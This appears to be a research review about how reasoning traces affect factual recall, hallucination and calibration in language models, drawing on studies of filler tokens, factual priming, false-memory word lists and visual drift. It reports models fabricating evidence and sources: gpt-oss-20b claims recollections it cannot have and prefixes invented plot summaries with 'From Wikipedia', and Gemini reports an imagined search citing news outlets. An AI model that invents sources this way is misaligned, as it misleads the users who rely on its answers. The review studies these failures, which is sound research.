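Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked in *Thinking to Recall* why reasoning should help with a one-step question, such as who wrote a particular book. They tested three models that can run with reasoning on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B), so each model had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA Verified. The rest came from EntityQuestions and asked for a book's author, a product's maker, a musician's label or a person's spouse.

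The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being right, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Turning reasoning on raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at higher k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. This suggests that reasoning can produce right answers that the model would almost never give without it.

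The benefit doesn't seem to come from breaking a question into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions have a single step, and the more complex ones showed no greater benefit, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Pass@k doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that gives one right answer and 99 false ones has a perfect pass@100. A hundred varied guesses at a year would often include the right one, so the measure could rise just because reasoning made the guesses more varied. That is less likely on EntityQuestions, where the researchers chose question types with a very large number of possible answers.

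Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models have stored facts that they can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning.
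- To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the direction of the original sentence and two reversed it. For example, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but be unable to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

A fact counted as stored if the model usually succeeded on either storage task, and as known if it usually answered all four recall questions correctly. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but didn't know without it. If 30 facts in every 100 were in that state, reasoning would recover 12 to 20 of them.

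The gains were largest for obscure facts and reversed questions. When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could pick correct answers they failed to produce.

The gap between storage and recall comes partly from the definitions, because a fact had to pass only one storage task to count as stored but all four recall questions to count as recalled. The article's text may also have helped models infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, so models have probably stored far fewer of the facts behind the obscure questions on which they fabricate most.

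Even so, these results support the view that reasoning helps with closed-book questions by retrieving stored facts. If the model never stored the answer, the same search can retrieve only related facts.

### A trace with no content

Reasoning might help because of what the trace contains, or because generating more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers. To separate these explanations, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer again.

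| | No reasoning | Repeated "Let me think." | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | about 28% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | about 57% |

The figures show accuracy for a single answer. The full-reasoning figures come from a slightly smaller set of questions, so the comparison with the last column is approximate.

The meaningless text produced at least three-quarters of the gain in accuracy. A further test used the sentence once instead of repeating it, to check whether turning on the model's reasoning mode was enough to explain the improvement. Accuracy was lower than with the longer text, so the extra length itself helped.

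In one example, the researchers asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, though in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't perform. It also answered 2018 after the long meaningless trace, but not after the short one.

More filler was not always better. To measure its effect, the researchers combined the results for all values of k from 1 to 100 into one score:

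Ω = Σ k × gₖ / Σ k

Here gₖ is the relative improvement in pass@k over the same model without reasoning, and the score gives larger values of k more weight. On SimpleQA Verified, the score rose until the text was about 2,000 tokens long, then fell at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

This decline is hard to explain if long traces do harm only through their content. "Let me think." contains no false claims, related names or tentative guesses, yet repeating it too many times still made the model perform worse. The cause may be specific to the experiment, since the model had probably never seen thousands of repetitions of one sentence in training. But lower accuracy after a long trace doesn't by itself show that something in the trace misled the model.

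### Facts without the trace

Meaningless text never matched full reasoning on pass@k, so the content of the trace also mattered. Traces for these simple questions mostly listed possible answers, mentioned related facts or described a search, and rarely contained a logical argument. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. They call this factual priming and borrowed the idea from spreading activation in human memory.

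To test it, they used a language model to extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that restated the question and any that identified the correct answer or the model's final answer as the solution. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining facts, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of the trace with reasoning on. The control conditions used meaningless text of the same length.

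The facts helped in both cases. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with the facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text. The facts could still mention the correct answer in another context, which might have given it away. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

Their main example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the same list without the tenth king, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

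The example of Nepal's kings is a little too favourable to priming, because a list of the first nine narrows down who the tenth could be. Other facts about the kings would be a better test of priming, because they would be related to the answer without narrowing it down.

The larger experiment has a similar gap, because it compared related facts with meaningless text but not with facts about something else. It therefore shows that factual content helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on the facts being related to the question. Spreading activation predicts that closely related facts should help more than distant ones of equal length. It also predicts a risk, because facts about Nepal's kings should make the wrong kings easier to retrieve as well as the right one.

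A fuller test would supply both related and unrelated facts for questions whose answers the model has stored and for questions whose answers it hasn't. If association both helps and misleads, related facts should produce more correct answers than unrelated facts in the first group, and more confident wrong answers in the second. Calderon and colleagues' storage test could sort the questions into these groups.

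### When a recalled fact is false

The model generates the related facts itself, so some of them may be false. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took up to 100 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces and checked every fact in them with a separate web search. They left out traces that contained no facts and traces with facts that the search could neither confirm nor refute. The table shows how often the remaining traces led to a correct final answer.

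| | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions alone could produce this gap, since they tend to cause both kinds of error. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained a false fact and at least ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate of the first group against that of the second. A slope of 1 would indicate no difference, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

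If these lines pass close to zero, a question that the model answers correctly in 50% of its accurate traces would have a success rate of about 42% or 43% in the others, a much smaller gap than the first comparison suggested. Chance may account for some of this gap. With only ten traces, a true success rate of 50% can easily be measured as 30% or 70%, and regression toward the mean would then flatten the fitted line even if there were no real difference.

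The remaining gap is also only a correlation, because the researchers found the false facts in the traces rather than putting them there. For example, a model might confuse two people with the same name at the start of a trace. That confusion could cause both a false birthplace and a wrong answer, so correcting the birthplace would not fix the answer. Longer traces also have more opportunities to include a false fact. The checking model also had instructions to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have mislabelled some obscure but true facts.

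To test whether a false recalled fact causes wrong answers, researchers could replace one true fact in a reasoning trace with a false one and have the model answer again. Yang and colleagues inserted misleading text into models' reasoning and showed that it can cause wrong answers, but the passages were long and most of the problems were in mathematics and science.

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system used only certain traces.

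| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that contain facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

All three rows use the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. Requiring the facts in a trace to be correct, rather than only requiring the trace to contain facts, added just 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. False intermediate facts may therefore cause few of this model's errors, even if they are harmful when they occur. The estimate could be too low because the researchers left out a few dozen questions that had no suitable traces.

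This method isn't practical for answering questions, since a system that can search the web for every fact in a trace could search for the answer instead. The researchers suggest using such checks as a reward in training, so models learn to recall accurate facts without searching.

None of these comparisons separates wrong answers from abstentions, so part of the effect of a false fact in a trace may be more abstention rather than more fabrication.

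### Testing models with lists of related words

Three groups of researchers have given language models versions of the DRM task, with apparently conflicting results.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 word lists in the first message of a conversation and then asked about 168 words, one at a time. They tested six open models with 30 variations of the prompt. The larger models almost never accepted a lure, the related word missing from each list, such as "sleep". People accept about 70% of the lures from these lists.

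Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 on 120 words from eight lists. It recognised every studied word but also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. They conclude that GPT-4.1 shows a human-like effect. Two smaller open models rejected every lure.

In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with memory systems based on embeddings, which store each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. The embedding systems accepted a word if it was close enough to the average of the studied words. The researchers set the first system's threshold so that it accepted no unrelated words.

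| System | Form in which the list was available | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2 72B | Text in the conversation | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text in the conversation | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Text in the conversation | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text in the conversation | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Text in the conversation | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Text in the prompt | 0% |
| First embedding memory | Embeddings only | 58.3% |
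| Second embedding memory | Embeddings only | 20.8% |

Access to the list explains the largest difference in the table. A language model can compare "sleep" with the exact words in its context, while an embedding memory can only measure how similar the meanings are. Ray Barman and colleagues prove that this makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose that a memory gives a word with embedding x the score s(x) = w · x, where w represents the query, and accepts any word that scores at least τ. If the lure's embedding c is a weighted average of the studied words' embeddings, with positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1, then:

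s(c) = Σ aᵢ s(xᵢ) ≥ τ

If every studied word scores at least τ, their average must too, so the memory can reject a lure equal to that average only by also rejecting at least one studied word. Real lures are only close to such averages, so the result holds for them as long as the studied words clear the threshold by a large enough margin.

Ray Barman and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's perfect score to explicit reasoning. But Qwen2.5 isn't a reasoning model, and the test asked only for "yes" or "no", so exact matching is a simpler explanation.

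The first two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4.1 made an associative error on roughly one lure in nine, far less often than people do. It also made errors on 5.3% of the other unstudied words, which suggests that some of its mistakes were unrelated to association. The studies used different models, prompts and numbers of lists, so we can't say why GPT-4.1 did worse than some much smaller models.

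Cao and colleagues found stronger interference in a different test. GPT-4.1 read 32 sentences that each placed a person in a location, then had to distinguish these from new combinations of the same people and locations. Its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and location appeared once and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

A larger version of the test used invented names and nearly 2,000 questions in one conversation. The model continued to recognise almost all of the real pairs, but it accepted 13% of the false ones near the start and 65% near the end. So having the list in its context didn't always stop the model from confusing related items, especially as the conversation grew. But the questions repeated the same names, so this result doesn't separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of more related material.

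None of these tests shows how a reasoning trace affects associative errors. De Langis and colleagues excluded reasoning models to match the quick responses that researchers ask of people, and Cao and colleagues tested models that don't normally generate a trace. The tests also differ from closed-book questions, where the model has no text to check. For a closer parallel, researchers could train a model on word lists, remove the lists and then ask about them with short and long traces.

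### Drifting away from an image

Drift is easier to measure with questions about images, because researchers can check whether each object a model mentions is in the picture. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of visual perception.

The researchers also examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The reasoning models attended less to the image and more to the user's instructions, and the shift grew as traces became longer. In one example, a model correctly reported a grey wall after a normal trace but answered incorrectly after a longer one.

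Attention weights add up to 1, so the image's share tends to fall as the text gets longer, and a smaller share doesn't prove that the model stopped using the image. Changes in the model's answers are better evidence. When Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning within five models, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. The models did best on perception questions with short or moderate reasoning traces, but longer traces helped with mathematical questions about images. The models also did worse with a trace that had no content than with normal reasoning.

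Models with longer traces were not always less accurate. On 500 perception questions, ThinkLite-VL-7B was right 63.3% of the time with traces of about 110 tokens, R1-OneVision-7B was right 55.7% of the time with about 163 tokens, and OpenVLThinker-7B was right 59.2% of the time with about 188 tokens. These models had different training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, tested association more directly. They divided the reasoning traces of R1-OneVision-7B into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as normal or associative, and three graduate students checked the labels. The rate of invented visual details was about five times as high in the associative segments as in the normal ones. Answers also contained more invented details when the traces before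 them did.

The labels may have exaggerated the difference. A sentence about a dog can look associative because the dog isn't in the picture, and the label then partly depends on the error it is supposed to predict.

Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing how models choose their words. For each possible next token y, they calculated a score E(y) from 0 to 1 that measures how uncertain the model is about the token's support in the image. When the score of the chosen token was above a threshold, a program adjusted the probabilities:

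new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(−αE(y))

The adjustment, whose strength is set by the constant α, makes tokens with little clear support in the image less likely and barely changes well-supported ones. In one model, GRIT-3B, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects also rose slightly, so the model hadn't just lost the ability to describe pictures.

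This is the strongest evidence here that drift causes fabrication, because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. But the method targets words with weak visual support, whether or not they arose by association, so it supports the broader claim that keeping a model closer to the evidence reduces invention.

In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models with images and questions designed to mislead. They collected 5,000 images and wrote three questions about each. The first was simple, such as how many people are present, the second contained a misleading hint, and the third began with a false premise. Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 82% on the first type to 55% on the second and 45% on the third.

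Reasoning models were more vulnerable than the chat models they were built from, and less well calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.188 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.325 for its reasoning counterpart, QVQ-72B. Training could explain both differences, so Fang and colleagues also told five chat models to reason step by step, which left their parameters unchanged. Accuracy fell in all five, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

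That experiment shows that starting to reason can do harm when a question is misleading, but it doesn't show what happens as reasoning gets longer. Association is also not the only possible cause. Fang and colleagues describe models that settle on one interpretation early and keep adding detail to it, which is as much a failure to reconsider as a drift towards related ideas.

In newer models, the effect depends on what a question requires. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two Claude models with and without reasoning on questions about information in the prompt. It distinguishes perceptual questions, which a model can answer by reading carefully, from causal ones, which require it to work out what would happen next.

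| Model | Perceptual errors, without → with reasoning | Causal errors, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |

The researchers suggest that reasoning about causes gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. They didn't test that explanation, but it fits the difference between the two kinds of question. The models could return to the answer while they reasoned if it was in the prompt, but when they had to go beyond the prompt, each new step depended more on what they had already generated.

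## Do models treat their own guesses as evidence?

The last proposed mechanism is that a model relies on its own earlier guess as if it had come from somewhere else. Some traces look much like this, and in experiments a model's earlier answer can raise its confidence without any new information. But the effect depends on the answer being labelled as the model's own, which is almost the reverse of a source-monitoring error. Some reasoning models also get better at judging their own reliability as they reason.

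### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

Zhao and colleagues published the full trace in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The correct year was 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2008 three times before settling on 2005. Besides the CV and the list of fellows, the evidence it invented included an announcement of the award that it claimed to recall reading. It also wrote that the society had named its first fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the right answer. Yet in the same trace, the model wrote that it had no internet access and repeatedly expressed doubt about 2005.

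In other traces, the invented support came with a named source. When gpt-oss-20b answered a FRAMES question about a video game's villain, it wrote "From Wikipedia" before a plot summary that was largely made up. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give the amount of a bond in a Florida criminal case. It imagined carrying out a search and reported that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all gave $2 million. The real figure was $3,000. With half the token budget, the model ran out of room before the imaginary search and abstained. (Google shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the original wording may have been different.)

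Zhao and colleagues also measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in its traces. On SimpleQA, they appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the average fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The model also repeated its wrong answers more at higher effort, often alongside invented details. The researchers see this as a sign of confirmation bias.

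The positions are weaker evidence than they seem because they are percentages of the trace's length. On SimpleQA, the model's traces became more than eight times as long at high effort. For example, 45.7% of the way through a 100-token trace is about token 46, while 17.2% of the way through an 800-token trace is about token 138. Measured in tokens, the wrong answers therefore probably appeared later at high effort. Longer traces also leave more room for repetition, and the two sets of errors come partly from different questions, since at high effort the model attempted many that it had previously declined.

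An early wrong answer and a matching final answer could also both result from a preference the model already had. If a model already gives 2005 a higher probability than any other year, it will tend to mention 2005 early and give it as the final answer, even if nothing in between has any influence. Right answers might appear just as early and recur just as often, but the analysis covers only wrong ones. Removing the guess from the trace and seeing what changes would be a better test.

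### What would count as the mistake?

Bayes' rule offers a way to define the mistake precisely. It says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a claim is true:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a model gives 2005 a 10% chance of being the right year. If it learned nothing about the year in training, it is equally likely to generate "I recall reading 2005" whether or not 2005 is correct. Generating that sentence is therefore not evidence for 2005, and the chance should stay at 10%.

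If the model instead treated each such sentence as an independent report that was three times as likely if 2005 was correct as if it was wrong, its estimate of the chance that 2005 was correct would rise to 25% after one sentence, 50% after two and 75% after three. A model that abstained below 50% would answer after the second sentence, even though it had no new evidence.

Some increase in confidence is justified when a model has stored the answer, because what it recalls is more likely to be right. But repeated recollections in one trace aren't independent, since each depends on the text before it.

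Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a formal model of this process called "hypothesis lock-in". A language model first picks an answer, then generates reasoning that tends to support it, and finally bases its confidence on how consistent that reasoning is. Under these assumptions, confidence grows as the reasoning gets longer, but accuracy depends only on the first answer. The 2005 trace doesn't quite fit, because the language model started with 2008.

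Their experiment gives the idea little support. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with several reasoning budgets, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both describe the same responses, because the average gap can't be smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy.

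### Does confidence rise along a trace?

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) removed the answer from the trace, though their questions were about images. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. As the reasoning went on, this probability rose at almost the same rate for wrong and right answers, so it became a poor guide to which answers were right.

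The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfectly. For Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,900 questions, the score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. They then blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning trace and measured the probability of the same answer again. This raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The mentions of the answer had therefore caused most of the drop.

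This is the most direct evidence that a conclusion in a trace increases a model's apparent confidence in it. But a word that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, whether or not the answer is correct. When Welch and colleagues asked the models directly whether their answers were correct, reasoning didn't systematically raise the probability of "yes". Confidence also tended to be lower when traces were longer, probably because harder questions take more reasoning. The experiment kept the final answer fixed, so it doesn't show whether removing the early mentions would have made the model change its answer or abstain.

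Evidence from factual questions without images is more favourable to reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked six reasoning models to state how confident they were in each answer. These models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical figures in the published tables, probably by mistake, so the count may be slightly off.)

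The researchers also cut the traces off at every 10% of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each point. Accuracy changed little, but the reasoning models' confidence generally became a better guide to whether they were right as the traces got longer. Non-reasoning models that wrote out their working showed no consistent improvement. In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the right answer, the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled another of his reforms, fell when it considered Pericles as an answer, and rose again when it ruled him out.

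Yoon and colleagues edited this model's traces to find out which parts mattered, then had it state its confidence again. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

| Version of the trace | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
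| No trace | 0.150 | 0.359 |

When the trace contained only support for the final answer, the model was as accurate as with the full trace but about as badly calibrated as with no trace. One-sided elaboration therefore made it overconfident, and considering other answers helped prevent this. Extending the reasoning by adding "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration further.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the rise in fabrication at high effort. Two of the models came from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, and none of the smaller models from those families became consistently worse when Zhao and colleagues lengthened their reasoning. The clear increases came mostly from OpenAI's models, and none of these studies tracked how those models' confidence changed as they reasoned. *Don't Think Twice* found that a larger reasoning budget made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident in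 rating possible carcinogens, as it did with climate statements.

Training can also teach a model to use its trace to judge an answer, not only to support it. After training with the method described in *CALIBER* (2026), models raised their confidence more during reasoning when their answers turned out to be right than when they were wrong.

### Does it matter whose claim it is?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that telling a model that a guess was its own made the model trust it more. If models mistook their own guesses for outside evidence, this should have made them trust the guess less. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. The model answered once and was then asked for a final answer, with its first answer either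 still visible or replaced with "xx". The researchers also added advice supposedly from another model.

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first one, averaged over all types of advice.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with the latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

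Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed it. The earlier answer gave the model no new information about the city, so becoming more confident because of it is double counting, which violates Bayes' rule. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

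Simple copying doesn't explain the result. In an easier task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it about three-quarters of the time. The results also count against confirmation bias in the strict sense of giving too much weight to agreeing evidence. When the first answer was hidden, the model responded to agreeing advice about as strongly as it should under Bayes' rule, but it responded to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should.

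Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own reply. For example, "The answer is 3" might follow a question about 1 + 1. Fourteen non-reasoning models often corrected the user but let the same error stand in their own reply. Tsui measured the difference as:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after own error / success rate after user's error)

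If a model reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot would be 65%, close to the 64.5% average Tsui found. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. This may help explain why adding "Wait" didn't make any model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments consistently worse.

In both experiments, models scrutinized a claim less when it appeared to be their own. In one forced-fabrication experiment, by contrast, people trusted an answer more when someone else had supplied it than when they had invented it. A model that relies on its own guesses may therefore be keeping its output consistent with them, as in the snowballing errors described earlier, rather than confusing their source.

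Neither experiment closely matches a reasoning trace about an obscure fact. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, which were mostly mathematics and logic. On school mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered slightly more often from errors in its own reply (92%) than from errors in the user's message (89%). Models caught only 4% to 11% of the mistakes they had actually made, including factual ones, when Tsui presented those mistakes as a user's.

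### Can models tell their own words from a user's?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested source judgements directly. They gave six open models pairs of related words from DRM lists. For some pairs the model had to copy the second word, and for others it had to generate one. It then had to label each second word as supplied or self-generated.

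When asked immediately, the models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words varied, mainly because they sometimes failed to copy those words correctly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. The table shows their average accuracy with and without feedback on whether each response was right.

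| | Own words | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Overall | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models scored higher on supplied words mostly because they tended to answer "external". A model that always gave that answer would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own. The average of the two columns is about 57% with or without feedback, so the models could barely tell the sources apart. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the others. A version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations without feedback.

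People tend to err in a similar direction, mistaking words they imagined for words they saw. But the "delay" was only more turns in the same conversation, which in principle still contained every word. Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on how much text the model could read at the software's default. If that limit was too short for the whole conversation, some early words would have dropped out, and the model could only have guessed about them.

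None of the six models is a reasoning model, and their task was to separate the user's words from their own, so these tests did not cover reasoning traces. In a closed-book trace, the model writes everything after the question. The harder problem there is to tell a fact it retrieved from one it made up, and nothing in the format of the text marks the difference. A model could score perfectly on word pairs and still be unable to tell whether "2005" came from training or from a guess.

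### How a trace differs from a memory

Unlike a witness whose memory has faded, the model that answered "2005" still had its "maybe" word for word in the context window, along with its note that it had no internet access. It failed to use this information. A closer human match would be the participants in Lindsay and Johnson's picture experiment, who avoided the error when asked to consider the source.

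False memories in the experiments on people are mostly about their own past, whereas SimpleQA questions are about the world. People often know a fact without remembering where they learned it, which isn't a false memory. A model's knowledge is usually like this from the start, because training changes its parameters without keeping a record of each page. When gpt-oss-20b generated "I recall reading that list", it had no such record to support this claim about its own past.

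The support a model invents has a lasting effect only if the conversation continues, or if someone saves the text and gives it to a model again. In a new conversation, the same model starts again with the same parameters and may decline to answer the same question. In people, by contrast, a false memory can emerge weeks after the interview.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

Research on judgement offers a rival comparison to false memories, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when people don't mistake it for a real one. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The results, published in 1978, showed that people considered the outcome they had imagined more likely.

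Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991. He argued that people become more confident in a hypothesis when a task makes them treat it as true for a while, because they then interpret and seek evidence from that point of view. Asking people to explain a different outcome can reduce the effect.

This fits much of the evidence better than false memory does. The change is immediate, can concern any fact about the world, and can happen while people know they are imagining. It also matches Yoon and colleagues' finding that the model became more overconfident when they removed the alternatives from a trace and left only the case for its answer. Imagination inflation may be partly an effect of this kind, because many studies of it measured belief rather than memory.

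The two accounts predict different remedies. If the problem is confusion about sources, labelling each guess in the trace as a guess should lower the model's confidence in it. If the problem is one-sided explanation, labelling should have little effect, but making the model argue for a second answer should help. Researchers could test both remedies on the same closed-book questions, using a randomly chosen year as the first guess so that the model's prior belief couldn't explain the result.

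The explanation effect accounts less well for Gemini's imaginary search. Arguing for $2 million might make that figure seem more likely, but it doesn't explain why the model attributed it to CNN and *The New York Times*. A source-monitoring error describes that case better. A simpler possibility is that descriptions of searches in the model's training text are usually followed by their results.
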